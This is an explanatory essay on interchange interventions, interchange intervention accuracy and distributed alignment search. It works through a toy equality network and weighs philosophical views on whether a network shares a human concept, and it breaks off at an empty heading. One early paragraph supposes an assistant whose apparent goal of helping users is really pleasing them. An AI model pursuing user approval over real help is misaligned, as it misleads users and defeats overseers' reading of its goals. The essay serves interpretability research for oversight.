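# Causal abstraction and interchange interventions as tests of whether a neural network shares a human concept

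## How interchange interventions test for a human concept

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its hidden state, which the next layer uses in its own computation. Nobody decides in advance what these numbers represent. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs are right, and the hidden states end up encoding whatever information helps produce those outputs. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what hidden states encode. Mechanistic interpretability, a part of that field, does this by studying the individual steps of the network's computation.

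In an interchange intervention, one of the field's basic experiments, a researcher runs a network on one input, replaces part of its hidden state with the value that part takes on another input, and lets the run finish. If the output changes as a simple, human-written model of the task predicts, the researcher has some evidence that the replaced part plays the role of a variable in that model. Researchers often also claim that the network contains the human's variable, such as "these two are the same" or "the country this city is in". That claim may be wrong, because the state inside the network could be something other than the human's concept that plays the same role on the tested inputs.

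*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists interpreting how AI systems develop and represent goals internally as a direction for future work. It also suggests that researchers might find and intervene on representations of harmful concepts such as deception or malice. Both plans depend on labeling the representations correctly. Suppose researchers find a state in an AI assistant that seems to track whether the assistant has helped the user, but helping users also pleased them in every conversation tested. A state that tracks pleasing users would have passed the same tests. Anyone who infers the system's goal from that state may therefore be wrong, and the mistake will show only in conversations where the helpful answer is unwelcome.

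*ANNs and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) concludes that artificial neural networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. It also finds that the single units supposed to represent a concept often respond to it only weakly, and do not share its functional role.

A common way to look for a concept is to train a probe, which is a second, usually small, model that predicts some property of the input from the first model's hidden state. If a probe can predict from the state whether two faces have the same expression, then the state contains that information, but the network may not use it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that success with any kind of probe does not guarantee that the probed vector plays a causal role in the network's behaviour. Some methods are mathematically guaranteed to recover a feature uniquely, but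 *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that even this leaves open whether the model computes with the feature. To find out, researchers have to change the information and see what happens downstream.

### Swapping a variable

The vocabulary for such experiments comes from the theory of causation. Geiger and colleagues define a causal model as a set of variables, a range of possible values for each variable, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that computes its value from the values of the others. A neural network is a causal model in this sense, with the individual activations as its variables and the weighted sums and simple non-linear functions that produce them as its mechanisms. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves every other mechanism unchanged.

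An explainer from the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that always adds three numbers correctly. The network may add the first two numbers, store the third, and then add the stored number to the partial sum. A causal model of this guess has an intermediate variable S1 for the partial sum and another, w, for the third number. A causal model like this, with human-named variables, is called a high-level model of the network. On the input (1, 3, 5), S1 is 4 and the output is 9. On (4, 5, 6), S1 is 9 and the output is 15. If the high-level model is run on (1, 3, 5) again with S1 set to 9, the value from the other run, the output becomes 9 + 5 = 14.

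Suppose the researcher suspects that a hidden unit, L3, has the same role as S1. To test this, the researcher repeats the last step on the network, running it on the base input, (1, 3, 5), but overwriting L3 with the value it takes on the source input, (4, 5, 6). An output of 14 would support the guess. The network would instead output 9 if its later layers ignored L3, 12 if L3 carried only the first number, and 15 if L3 carried the whole sum. A single match could still be luck, so the researcher has to repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. If the network and the high-level model agree on all of them, L3 has the same causal role in the network as S1 has in the high-level model, where a variable's causal role is what determines its values and what those values affect.

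Researchers also call this operation activation patching. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, traces it through two lines of work. The first applied a general theory of how causal models at different levels of detail relate to each other, and produced the score defined below. The second began with mediation analysis, which finds the intermediate steps through which a cause has its effect. Vig and colleagues used mediation analysis in 2020 to follow gender bias through the layers of a language model.

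Some notation makes the score exact. Write N for the network and H for the high-level model. Let Z be the part of the network's state under test, and X the high-level variable that it supposedly matches. N(b; Z ← Z(s)) is the network's output on base input b when Z holds the value it takes on source input s, and H(b; X ← X(s)) is the high-level model's output under the matching swap. For n pairs of base and source inputs, interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is

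IIA = (1/n) · Σᵢ match(bᵢ, sᵢ),

where match(b, s) is 1 if N(b; Z ← Z(s)) and H(b; X ← X(s)) give the same answer, and 0 if they differ. In words, IIA is the share of swaps after which the network's output is the one that the high-level model predicts.

If the base and the source are always the same input, swaps change nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues point out. IIA adds information only when the two inputs differ. A network may have perfect accuracy on its task and still score badly under these swaps. The Stanford AI Lab describes such networks as having found good solutions that are unsystematic by the high-level model's standard.

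The choice of pairs also determines how high a useless part of the state can score. If later layers ignore a part of the state, overwriting it never changes the output, so the network keeps giving its answer to the base input. When X is a yes-or-no variable whose value always matters to the answer, that output matches the predicted answer exactly when base and source agree on X. The ignored part therefore scores 50% if they agree on half the pairs, and 90% if they agree on nine pairs in ten. An IIA figure means little without the tested distribution, which is the set of base and source inputs the researcher used for the swaps, with their frequencies.

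### The abstraction condition

IIA is a practical measure of something stricter. Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one, and it holds when matched interventions on the two have matching effects. It needs a translation, τ, which takes states of the network to states of the high-level model. The part of the translation that says which piece of the network's state corresponds to which high-level variable, and which values correspond to which, is the alignment map. The condition is then

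τ(N(x; i)) = H(τ(x); τ(i))

for every input x and every low-level intervention i that has a high-level counterpart τ(i). There are two routes from the same starting point. On the left, intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the result. On the right, translate first, and then perform the corresponding intervention on the high-level model. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) takes the agreement of these two routes as the formal sense in which a vector inside a network carries a concept.

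In constructive abstraction, the basic version of the theory, each high-level variable gets its own group of low-level variables. The groups don't overlap, and the map may ignore leftover low-level variables. Geiger and colleagues break the move from network to high-level model into three operations: dropping the ignored variables, merging each group into a single variable, and merging values so that many different settings of a group count as one high-level value. For example, a thousand patterns of activation might all count as "true". Merging values is legitimate only if they have the same effects when described in the high-level model's terms.

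The condition fails if the routes disagree for even one intervention. Networks that have learned a messy task rarely meet it exactly, so researchers use IIA instead. IIA is a weaker test because it compares only outputs, whereas the condition covers every high-level variable, and because it covers only the pairs that researchers tested. *PLOT* (2026) therefore treats a high IIA as evidence for the alignment only on the pairs that researchers tested, and not as proof that the abstraction condition holds.

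In an interchange analysis, the alignment map covers only hidden values that the network reaches on some actual input. Geiger and colleagues build the map by running the network on each input, computing the high-level variable for that input, and pairing the hidden value with the variable's value. Hidden values that no input in the set produces therefore have no translation. The set of inputs supplies the test cases and also determines which hidden values the map is defined on. If the set is enlarged, the old map may have no consistent extension.

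### Searching for the right directions

The addition example assumed that the researcher had a particular hidden unit in mind. This seldom works in a trained network, because one unit usually takes part in several variables and one variable usually spreads over many units. Whole-state patching avoids having to choose units by copying the entire hidden state at some location. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* calls this a crude baseline, since a single state in a language model probably carries more variables than it has dimensions, and swapping the whole state replaces them all at once.

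Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty on a network with two hidden units. Its task is logical "and": the output should be true when both inputs are 1. To two decimal places, the hidden units are

h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2 and h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2,

which is the pair of inputs turned through 20 degrees. The network outputs true if h1 + h2 is above 1.8, and it gets all four cases right. The obvious high-level model has one variable for each input. Does h1 play the part of the first? Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. With its first variable switched to true, the high-level model outputs true. The network with h1 copied from the source has h1 + h2 = 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is too low, so it outputs false. Copying h2 instead gives 0.94 and fails as well.

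The network still encodes the variable, but along a slanted direction, p = (0.94, 0.34), which is the direction the hidden state moves when x1 changes. Swapping only the hidden state's component along p gives the patched state (−0.34, 0.94) + (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28). The two units sum to 1.88, and the network outputs true, as predicted. A source of (1, 0) gives the same patched state, even though its second input differs from the base's, because the swap doesn't change the component perpendicular to p.

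Although anyone can read p from the weights here, nobody can read such directions from the weights of a large network. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead finds them by gradient descent, the same method of small downhill steps used to train networks. For a single high-level variable, DAS works as follows.

1. Train the network on its task, or take one that already exists, and freeze its weights. Nothing in the network changes from here on.
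2. Write down the high-level model and pick a variable X. Build a training set of base and source inputs. The label for each pair is the output that the high-level model gives on the base when X takes its value from the source.
3. Choose a layer and a number of directions, k. If the hidden state there has d numbers, the directions are the columns of a d-by-k matrix P. Each column has length one and stands at right angles to the others, so PᵀP is the identity matrix. The search can start from random columns.
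4. For each pair, run the network on both inputs, record h_base and h_source, and form the patched state h_patched = h_base + PPᵀ(h_source − h_base).
5. Let the base run continue from h_patched. The loss for the pair is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the label, which for a definite label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives it.
6. Sum the loss over the pairs, adjust P to lower it while keeping the columns at right angles, and return to step 4.
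7. When the loss stops falling, fix P and measure IIA on held-out pairs, which played no part in the search.

The formula in step 4 extends the worked example from one direction to k directions. Multiplying the difference between the source and base states by Pᵀ gives its size along each direction, and multiplying those k numbers by P converts them into a change to the full state. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the operation in its original form, as rotating both states, swapping the chosen coordinates from source into base, and rotating back. With one variable, both descriptions give the same result, (I − PPᵀ)h_base + PPᵀh_source. In practice, they differ in what the search has to learn. The 2023 version learned a rotation of the whole state, which for BERT, a language model with 768 numbers in each hidden state, is a matrix of almost 590,000 entries. *Arithmetic in the Wild*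 (2026) describes DAS as learning only the narrow d-by-k matrix, which for BERT with k = 64 would have about 49,000 entries.

Researchers sometimes pay too little attention to step 7. The loss in step 5 rewards almost exactly what IIA measures, so the search is bound to score well on its own training pairs. In the DAS paper, Geiger and colleagues measured the accuracies in their main results on the training data and kept the best of three runs. These results include the perfect score for a network trained on the equality task below. Held-out pairs guard against a P that only fits particular examples, but not against a tested distribution that is too narrow, because researchers normally draw them from the same distribution as the training pairs.

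*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* adds a caution about the word "counterfactual", which researchers often use for the outputs that follow a swap. In Pearl's theory of causation, a counterfactual concerns one individual case and requires a justified account of what stays fixed in that case. A DAS score is useful, but it describes a regularity across a population of input pairs that researchers chose.

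### Two tasks

Two tasks recur in this research. The first is hierarchical equality, which asks whether the relation within one pair of objects is the same as the relation within another pair. The answer is "yes" for (A, A, B, B), where the objects match in both pairs, and for (A, B, C, D), where they match in neither. The answer is "no" for (A, B, C, C), where they match only in the second pair. Psychologists have long used the task to test whether children and animals can reason about relations between relations. The natural high-level model computes whether the first two objects are the same and whether the second two are the same, then compares the results.

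The other task is indirect object identification, in which a language model must identify which of two named people receives something. The correct continuation of "When Ann and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" is "Ann". One possible high-level model has a variable for whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and outputs the name in the other position. If the source is "When Ben and Sue went to the shop, Ben gave a coin to", where the repeated name came first, copying that variable into the run on Ann and Tom changes the predicted output from "Ann" to "Tom". If the variable held the repeated name itself, the swap would copy "Ben" instead, and that model would have no basis for choosing "Tom" over "Ann".

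### A network small enough to check by hand

For hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand so that the natural high-level model would be an exact abstraction of it. Its objects are three shapes, which makes 81 possible inputs, and they wrote code confirming that network and high-level model agree under all the matched swaps, including those that take a different source for each of the two intermediate variables. A smaller network of the same design fits on a page. It has four inputs, x1 to x4, each of which is 0 or 1. Its first hidden layer has four units:

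u1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), u2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), u3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), u4 = ReLU(x4 − x3).

ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. At most one of u1 and u2 is above zero, and their sum is the distance between x1 and x2. Call it d1. In the same way u3 + u4 is the distance between x3 and x4, or d2. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(d1 − d2), ReLU(d2 − d1), d1 and d2, and the last step combines these with the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99. The output is

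y = ReLU(|d1 − d2| − 0.99·(d1 + d2)),

and the network's answer is "yes" if y is 0 and "no" if y is above 0.

The last two weights must be negative. Geiger and colleagues print the corresponding weights of their larger network with a plus sign, evidently by mistake, since their formula for the output subtracts both terms. With +0.99, the small network would fail whenever both pairs differ, because d1 and d2 would both be 1, y would be 1.98, and the answer would be "no" instead of "yes". With −0.99, the network answers correctly for all four combinations. Two matching pairs give 0, two differing pairs give ReLU(−1.98) = 0, and one of each gives 1 − 0.99 = 0.01.

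The alignment map pairs the high-level variable "the first two are the same" with u1 and u2 together. The variable is true when u1 and u2 are equal, which happens only when both are 0. "The second two are the same" corresponds to u3 and u4 in the same way. With (1, 1, 0, 1) as the base and (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source, the intervention copies the values of u1 and u2 from the source run into the base run.

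| Run | Inputs | Hidden units u1 to u4 | Output y | Network's answer | High-level model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.01 | no | no |
| Source | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.01 | no | no |
| Base, with u1 and u2 from the source | (1, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | yes | yes |

In the base input, the first pair matches and the second does not, so the high-level model answers "no". The swap replaces the first pair's relation with "different" from the other input. The two relations now agree, so the high-level model's answer changes to "yes". The network's answer also changes to "yes", even though neither input produces a "yes" on its own.

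The result holds for every possible choice of inputs. There are 16 possible bases and 16 possible sources, which gives 256 swaps for the first pair and 256 for the second. After any of these swaps, d1 and d2 are still each 0 or 1, and the network handles all four combinations correctly. IIA is therefore 100% without any search for directions, which is about as good as a result can be by the field's standards.

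The same network shows the problem with the probe, which is that it can decode information the network doesn't use. When x1 and x2 differ, u1 is above zero if x1 is larger, and u2 is above zero if x2 is larger, so a probe on the first hidden layer could decode which is larger without error. But the next layer uses only the sum of u1 and u2. Replacing the source (1, 0, 0, 0) with (0, 1, 0, 0) therefore changes the copied values from (1, 0) to (0, 1) but leaves the output unchanged.

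### Outside the zeros and ones

Nothing in the formulas restricts the inputs to 0 and 1. Let them be any numbers, and keep the task: do both pairs match, or both differ? The hidden units now carry the size of a difference as well as the fact of one. Take the input (1, 0, 0.5, 0.501). Both pairs differ, so the right answer is "yes". But d1 is 1 and d2 is 0.001, and

y = 0.999 − 0.99 × 1.001 ≈ 0.008,

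which is above zero. The network's answer is "no".

The network goes wrong when both pairs differ and one difference is more than 199 times the other. Let d1 be the larger distance. The output is above zero when d1 − d2 > 0.99·(d1 + d2), which rearranges to 0.01·d1 > 1.99·d2, or d1 > 199·d2. Changing the weight only moves this limit. With 1 − ε in place of 0.99, the critical ratio is (2 − ε)/ε, which grows as ε shrinks but stays finite for any ε above zero. At ε = 0 the network stops working altogether, because a matching pair beside a differing one gives y = 0 and a wrong "yes".

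The network can detect a tiny difference within a pair. When one pair differs by 0.001 and the other matches exactly, y is 0.00001, which is still above zero, so the network correctly outputs "no". It goes wrong only when the difference in the other pair is very large.

The high-level model therefore fails wherever the line between "same" and "different" is drawn. It requires the distances 0, 0.001 and 1 to be sorted into two classes so that the answer is "yes" exactly when both pairs fall into the same class. Distances of 1 and 0 give "no", so 1 and 0 must be in different classes. Distances of 0 and 0.001 also give "no", so 0.001 must be in the same class as 1. Distances of 1 and 0.001 should then give "yes", but the network outputs "no". Merging all positive distances into the single value "different" is no longer a legitimate abstraction, because the merged values no longer have the same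 effects.

A rival high-level model does match the network on all real-numbered inputs and under all swaps between them. Its two variables are the distances themselves, and it answers "no" when the larger is more than 199 times the smaller. On inputs of 0 and 1, it makes the same predictions as the model with "same" and "different" for all 512 swaps, so no interchange intervention on those inputs could favour one model over the other.

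A much larger set of inputs can also hide the difference. If each member of a pair can be any multiple of 0.01 from 0 to 1, there are more than 100 million possible inputs, but the largest possible distance is only 100 times the smallest one above zero, so IIA for "same" is still 100%. If instead each pair matches half the time and otherwise has its two members drawn at random between 0 and 1, an intervention can fail, but only when both pairs differ and one difference is much larger than the other. IIA is then about 99.8%, and most people would attribute the missing 0.2% to noise.

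In this network, it hardly matters whether the variable is called "same" or "distance", because the formula shows what happens for any input. With a language model, there is no such formula, so the researcher must decide what to call the variable from the swaps, the score and the tested distribution. Calling it "same" lets the tested inputs settle what the variable stands for, while calling it "distance" also takes into account what it would do on inputs nobody has run. In choosing between these names, the researcher is already taking a position on what makes two concepts the same.

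## Philosophical arguments: does the same causal role make the same concept?

On inputs of 0 and 1, the "same" model and the "distance" model predicted the result of every swap equally well. A researcher who still says the small network has the concept "same" could be making any of three claims.

The weakest claim is that, on the tested inputs, the hidden state takes one set of values when the two objects match and another when they differ. A probe can check this without changing anything in the network.

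A stronger claim is about causal role, which is the claim an interchange test directly addresses. A high score is evidence about both what causes the state and what the state causes, but only on the tested distribution.

The strongest claim is that the state represents the two objects as matching. An interchange intervention alone cannot show this, because it tests only the state's causal role. Inferring content from causal role requires a further argument, and philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether any such argument works.

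All three claims compare the network with a high-level model, which is itself only a hypothesis about people. Psychologists would have to study whether a child solves the equality task by computing two relations and comparing them, because no experiment on a network can settle that question.

### Meaning as role

According to conceptual role semantics, a thought or word gets its meaning from the part it plays in thinking. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, describes this part as how an expression works in reasoning and deliberation and, through them, helps connect what the senses take in with what the body does. He imagines a thinker whose thoughts are sentences in the head, one of which is "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal". In this thinker, adding "Felix is a cat" tends to produce "Felix is an animal", adding "Felix is not an animal" tends to produce "Felix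 is not a cat", and wondering whether Felix is an animal sets off a search for "Felix is a cat". Because the arrow plays this role, it means "if ... then", whatever its shape.

If a thought's meaning is its role, interventions look like the right way to study it. *Semantics, conceptual role* (Block, 1998) includes in that role both the effects the thought has and those it would have had in other circumstances. Observation alone rarely reveals these counterfactual effects, but an interchange intervention can produce some of them on demand.

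The theory also allows differences of format, as an alignment map does. Block's example is a computer that accepts "3 + 4", converts it to binary, adds 11 and 100 to get 111, and displays "7". If we ignore the conversion steps, the decimal and binary numerals have the same computational role. Similarly, a variable along a slanted direction in a network can have the same role as a variable that a researcher wrote as "true" or "false".

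Conceptual role is only part of total causal role, so somebody has to decide which effects count. Block compares conceptual role to the culinary role of herring, which includes how herring affect human dining but not any amusement they give penguins.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives causal role a smaller part in explaining content. He thinks theories based on inference alone have had little success in explaining content, except perhaps for logical words. On his account, internal states have content only if the system carries out a task through a series of internal steps, and the states involved correlate with things outside the system, or mirror their structure, in ways that help explain how it succeeds.

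Shea's reason for taking the internal steps seriously is that errors spread through them in a pattern. Suppose a system works out the colour and motion of small patches, then combines them to find how whole surfaces move. A mistake about a patch's colour tends to cause a mistake about a surface, but without feedback, a mistake about the surface can't cause one about the patch. In an interchange intervention, researchers deliberately introduce such a mistake and trace its effects on later steps.

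Shea's exception for logical words makes hierarchical equality about the most favourable case for the role view, because sameness is close to being a logical notion. "The country this city is in" is a much less favourable case, because it seems to depend on actual cities and countries.

### How a network state could inherit content

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) apply the role view to networks. They imagine a three-year-old who solves the equality task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If we explain her success with the high-level model, we suggest that something in her head has the content "those two faces have the same expression", which raises the question of why it would have that content.

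Their answer starts by assuming that the inputs already represent shapes and expressions, and that the output already represents "yes" or "no". A variable in between then gets its content from its position, because it depends on the two expressions and the next step compares it with the relation between the shapes. If the high-level model is an abstraction of a network, the matching part of the network inherits that content. In their hand-built network, the two hidden units that receive the faces jointly represent whether the expressions are the same.

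The argument depends heavily on the assumption about inputs and outputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard make this assumption to simplify the discussion, and explicitly set aside the question of how inputs and outputs get their meaning. In a toy task, the researcher stipulates that 1 stands for a smile, so the content "these faces match" is equally stipulated.

The assumption is harder to grant for a language model, whose inputs are pieces of text. If the input "Paris" already refers to a city, a state computed from it might inherit the content "the country this city is in". But if the input stands only for a word, the inherited content may also be about words, roughly "the word that goes with 'Paris' as 'Japan' goes with 'Tokyo'". Both readings predict the same results when states are swapped between inputs.

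Inheritance also depends on which operations count as changing the variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit in which the variable D1 is 1 if the first pair of inputs matches and 0 if it doesn't. The variable D2 is the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four inputs and copies to the output. No component records whether the second pair matches, but an alignment map can recover this from D1 and D2, since the second pair matches exactly when they are equal.

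Suppose only the first pair matches in the base, so D1 = 1 and D2 = 0, and only the second pair matches in the source, so D1 = 0 and D2 = 0. The high-level model predicts that giving the base the source's second relation will change the answer to "yes". To make this swap in the circuit, the map decodes "match" from the source's two zeros, combines it with the base's D1 to compute that D2 should be 1, and writes that value in. The circuit then outputs "yes", as predicted, but it only copies the result of a comparison made by the intervention.

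Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that this circuit implements the high-level model in a minimal sense. They also concede that we might not want to explain its success by saying that it represents whether the faces match. The worry that a system can be mapped onto anything is familiar from older triviality arguments about what it takes for a physical system to run a program. At the least, the example shows that a causal role found through a map supports a claim about what the network represents only if the network, not the map, performs the computation.

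### Three conditions on representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns ideas that many philosophers share into three conditions that researchers can test, for example on a state that supposedly represents "these two faces match". She offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

The state must carry information about whether the faces match. A probe that predicts this on new examples is enough to show that it does. Harding adds that only the pattern of states across many inputs carries information. Even this condition therefore depends on which inputs are used.

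The network must also use the information to perform its task. Researchers can test this by removing the information, leaving the rest of the state alone, and seeing whether performance gets worse in the expected way. A language model that loses the information about whether a subject is singular should no longer reliably choose between "is" and "are". If it switches to "was", the researcher has damaged something else. Likewise, a network that loses the relation between the faces should no longer reliably choose between "yes" and "no", but it should still represent whether the shapes match. An interchange intervention is a stricter test because the output must change to a particular answer.

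Finally, the state must be able to misrepresent the faces. Harding's test starts from an input on which the network fails. Suppose one face smiles faintly, the other doesn't smile at all, and the network answers as if they matched. The researcher sets the state to "differ", again leaving everything else unchanged. If the answer improves, the state was misrepresenting the faces. If it doesn't, the fault probably lies elsewhere.

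In one sense, swaps make the third condition easy to meet. Any swap that changes the variable's value leaves the network in a state that doesn't match the base input, and the later layers then use the wrong value. Geiger, Harding and Icard use an intervention of this kind to argue that their high-level variable can misrepresent. However, Harding wants the condition to explain the mistakes a network makes on its own, and a mistake that a researcher forces on it doesn't explain those.

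### An error, or a different concept?

The small network in the previous section wrongly answers "no" on the input (1, 0, 0.5, 0.501), where both pairs differ. To apply Harding's test, we copy the hidden units for the second pair from a source in which that pair is (0, 1). Both distances are now 1, so y is 0 and the answer becomes "yes". It looks as though the network had misrepresented the second pair as matching.

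But the hidden units held 0.001, the correct distance between 0.5 and 0.501. Under the distance model, they misrepresented nothing, and changing 0.001 to 1 changed the answer because it changed the distance.

Geiger, Harding and Icard recognize that this difficulty is general. Whenever a network departs from a high-level model, there is another model with a variable that includes the departures. For example, "match" could be replaced by "match, or differ by a tiny amount when another pair differs by a lot". The new variable fits the network better, and by their own theory the network strictly implements the model that contains it. So anyone who calls the departures errors has to prefer the original, less accurate model.

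Philosophers of mind call a version of this the disjunction problem. In Shea's example, somebody sees an odd-looking fox and thinks "dog". If the thought meant "dog or brown, furry object", it would be true, and if meanings included enough such alternatives, no thought would ever be false.

Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the less accurate model may be preferable because it is simpler and so predicts more, or because a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and corrects it. Shea would justify the preference by what evolution or learning shaped the system to do. I think Shea's standard is the most convincing for a small trained network. If the training label is "yes" whenever both pairs differ, then answering "no" in that case is a mistake, even if some other rule describes that answer well.

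The standard for what counts as an error is harder to identify for language models. As Harding points out, they go through several kinds of training with different objectives, and people use them for tasks that nobody trained them to do. But for any network, that standard comes from outside the interchange interventions, so we can't tell from an IIA of 99.8% whether the missing 0.2% consists of errors about "same" or correct judgments about something else.

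*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out Harding's third condition, arguing that misrepresentation alone explains nothing and so needn't appear in a test for representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which asks when a model's internal states count as beliefs, finds the condition redundant for its purposes. Dropping it makes it easier to call the hidden units a representation, but doesn't settle whether they represent "match" or "distance".

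### Which part of the role counts

A famous objection to conceptual role semantics is that it makes concepts impossible to share. Fodor and Lepore (1991), in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, argue that if some of a belief's inferential connections fix its content, it is hard to deny that all of them do. Any difference between two people's beliefs would then make all their beliefs differ in content, so no two people would ever share one. Nobody could change their mind either, because the belief they rejected would never be the same one they had held.

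Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, uses rattling snakes to illustrate the problem. One person infers "this is dangerous" from "this is a rattling snake", and another doesn't. If the inference is part of what "snake" means, they mean different things by the word, so they aren't disagreeing about whether rattling snakes are dangerous.

One reply is to count only the inferences that hold by definition. Fodor and Lepore doubt that there is a principled line between these and the rest. Block adds that there would be too few of them to distinguish one concept from another. For example, "cats are grown-up kittens" and "dogs are grown-up puppies" have the same pattern if we ignore the words themselves, so they don't distinguish the concept of a cat from that of a dog.

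Block gives a better reply in his earlier paper. He proposes asking how similar two meanings are, and in what respects, instead of whether they are the same. He compares this to decision theory, which replaced believing or not believing with degrees of belief. He doesn't say how to measure the similarity, and he calls what counts as the same role the crucial question for his theory.

Interchange tests avoid the problem because the researcher has already chosen which part of the role counts. The high-level model is a short list of connections, for example that one variable depends on two objects and combines with another variable to give the answer. It omits everything else the state does. This is a good way to make the question testable, but the result applies only to the connections on the list.

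The high-level model covers only part of the concept "same". People who have the concept can apply it to tunes, signatures and birthdays. They can also infer that if A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. The small network has no step that could make this inference, and the high-level model doesn't require one. The network and the model may therefore match completely and still share only one use of the concept.

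IIA gives the rate of agreement on one use of a concept, for one set of inputs, so it is not the measure of similarity that Block wanted. A score of 90% doesn't mean that the network has nine-tenths of a concept, and a network that scores 90% on each of five uses might be closer to a person than one that scores 100% on a single use.

### The same role in a different world

The other classic objection comes from Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes and taps contain a different liquid, XYZ, instead of water. Your physical duplicate there calls XYZ "water" and has the same internal states as you. In Block's telling, each of you notices that your trousers are on fire, thinks "water puts out fires", and jumps into a swimming pool. The thoughts have the same role inside the head, but yours is about water and your twin's is about XYZ.

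It is easy to build a Twin Earth case for networks, using two copies of the small network. In one copy, a camera sets the last two inputs to 1 for a smiling face and 0 for a frowning one. In the other, a sensor sets them to 1 for a lit lamp and 0 for an unlit one. The copies have the same weights, so all 512 swaps give the same results in both, even though one copy has a state about faces and the other has a state about lamps.

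Block agrees with Putnam about reference but argues that meaning has two factors. One is conceptual role, which is inside the head and explains why you and your twin both jump. The other is the relation between the thought and the world, which explains why you are thinking about different liquids. Gilbert Harman prefers a single factor, with roles that extend outside the head to the things people perceive and act on. Block objects that Harman then has to build a theory of reference into the roles, so the two views differ in little but wording.

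On either version, swaps inside a network show only part of what determines content. The rest must come from facts about its sensors, its training or the people who wrote its training text. Harding describes two proposals for language models. Ellie Pavlick adds a causal theory of reference to conceptual role, while Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a model's task must itself involve the world, and that some recent training methods give models such tasks.

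The objection defeats the claim that internal role alone fixes content, but it matters much less for predicting what a network will do. The copy with the camera and the copy with the lamp sensor would behave identically on every sequence of zeros and ones. "Same" and "distance", by contrast, predict different answers on inputs the network could easily receive, so a researcher who picks the wrong one will make false predictions.

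Block discusses Jerry Fodor's point that a blind person and a sighted person can share the concept of water even though they recognise it differently, and he agrees that the shared reference is probably what matters most there. If so, on the two-factor view, a network's state could fail many swaps and still be about the same thing as the human's variable.

### Telling two concepts apart

Gottlob Frege's test works in the opposite direction, by looking for a difference between concepts. Two concepts are distinct if a rational person could accept a thought that contains one and doubt the thought that results from replacing it with the other. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both refer to Venus, but as Fodor and Lepore note, people can deny that they are the same thing without contradicting themselves. Similarly, someone can know that Cicero was an orator without knowing that Tully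 was, even though both names refer to the same man.

A researcher applying the test to a language model would have to change one of the two concepts without changing the other. For example, they could alter the model's internal state at the word "Cicero" until it answers that Cicero was a sailor, then ask about Tully in a separate prompt with the same kind of change in place. If the answers about Tully don't change, the model can keep the two concepts separate. The questions would have to be about the man, because a question about spelling would distinguish any two names.

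A negative result would be weaker evidence. The answers about Tully might change because the model has one concept with two names, or because it has two concepts and infers that what is true of Cicero is true of Tully. Frege also assumed a rational thinker, whereas a model that fails to update its answers about Tully may just have missed an inference.

The same idea can separate "same" from "distance" in the small network, but not through swaps between inputs of 0 and 1. The researcher needs either new inputs or an intervention that sets a distance by hand. In a larger network, setting a value by hand may produce a state the network never reaches when running normally.

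### What each view requires of a test

- If the same concept means the same values, a probe has to recover the variable from the state on held-out inputs. No intervention is necessary.
- If it means the same causal role, swaps have to produce the predicted outputs on held-out pairs, including pairs that separate the variable from its closest rivals. The network, and not the alignment map, has to do the computing.
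- If the concept has many uses, the researcher has to list the uses that count before testing, and report a result for each.
- On Harding's conditions, removing the information has to harm performance in the expected way, and correcting the state has to repair some of the network's own mistakes. The standard for a mistake can't come from the high-level model's fit.
- If content also depends on the world, the researcher needs evidence from outside the network about what its inputs stand for and what its training rewarded.
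- On Frege's test, one successful separation is evidence of two concepts. Failure to separate them counts for only as much as the range of interventions tried.

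## Mathematical results: what a perfect score implies

Most interchange experiments test only a sample of swaps, so a network with an IIA of 100% could still fail on untested ones. If there are no such failures and the abstraction condition from the first section holds exactly, we can find out what the network would do under any permitted intervention by running the high-level model instead. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the two then give matching results both with these interventions and without them. For example, someone who has never seen the small equality network's weights can work out what it would answer on (1, 1, 0, 1) if the first pair counted as different.

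The guarantee also covers combinations of interventions. A researcher can set "the first two are the same" without disturbing "the second two are the same", or set both in either order. Geiger and colleagues add in *Causal Abstraction* that if a circuit exactly abstracts a network, and a simpler model exactly abstracts the circuit, then the simpler model exactly abstracts the network.

An interchange analysis can copy only values that the network produces on actual inputs or in a run that already contains a swap, because the alignment map has no translation for any others. The small network's perfect score on inputs of 0 and 1 therefore implied nothing about a distance of 0.001.

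This restriction applies only to the copied value, not to the whole patched state. After a swap, the hidden state may combine values from two inputs in a way that no single input produces.

### Two inputs that always agree

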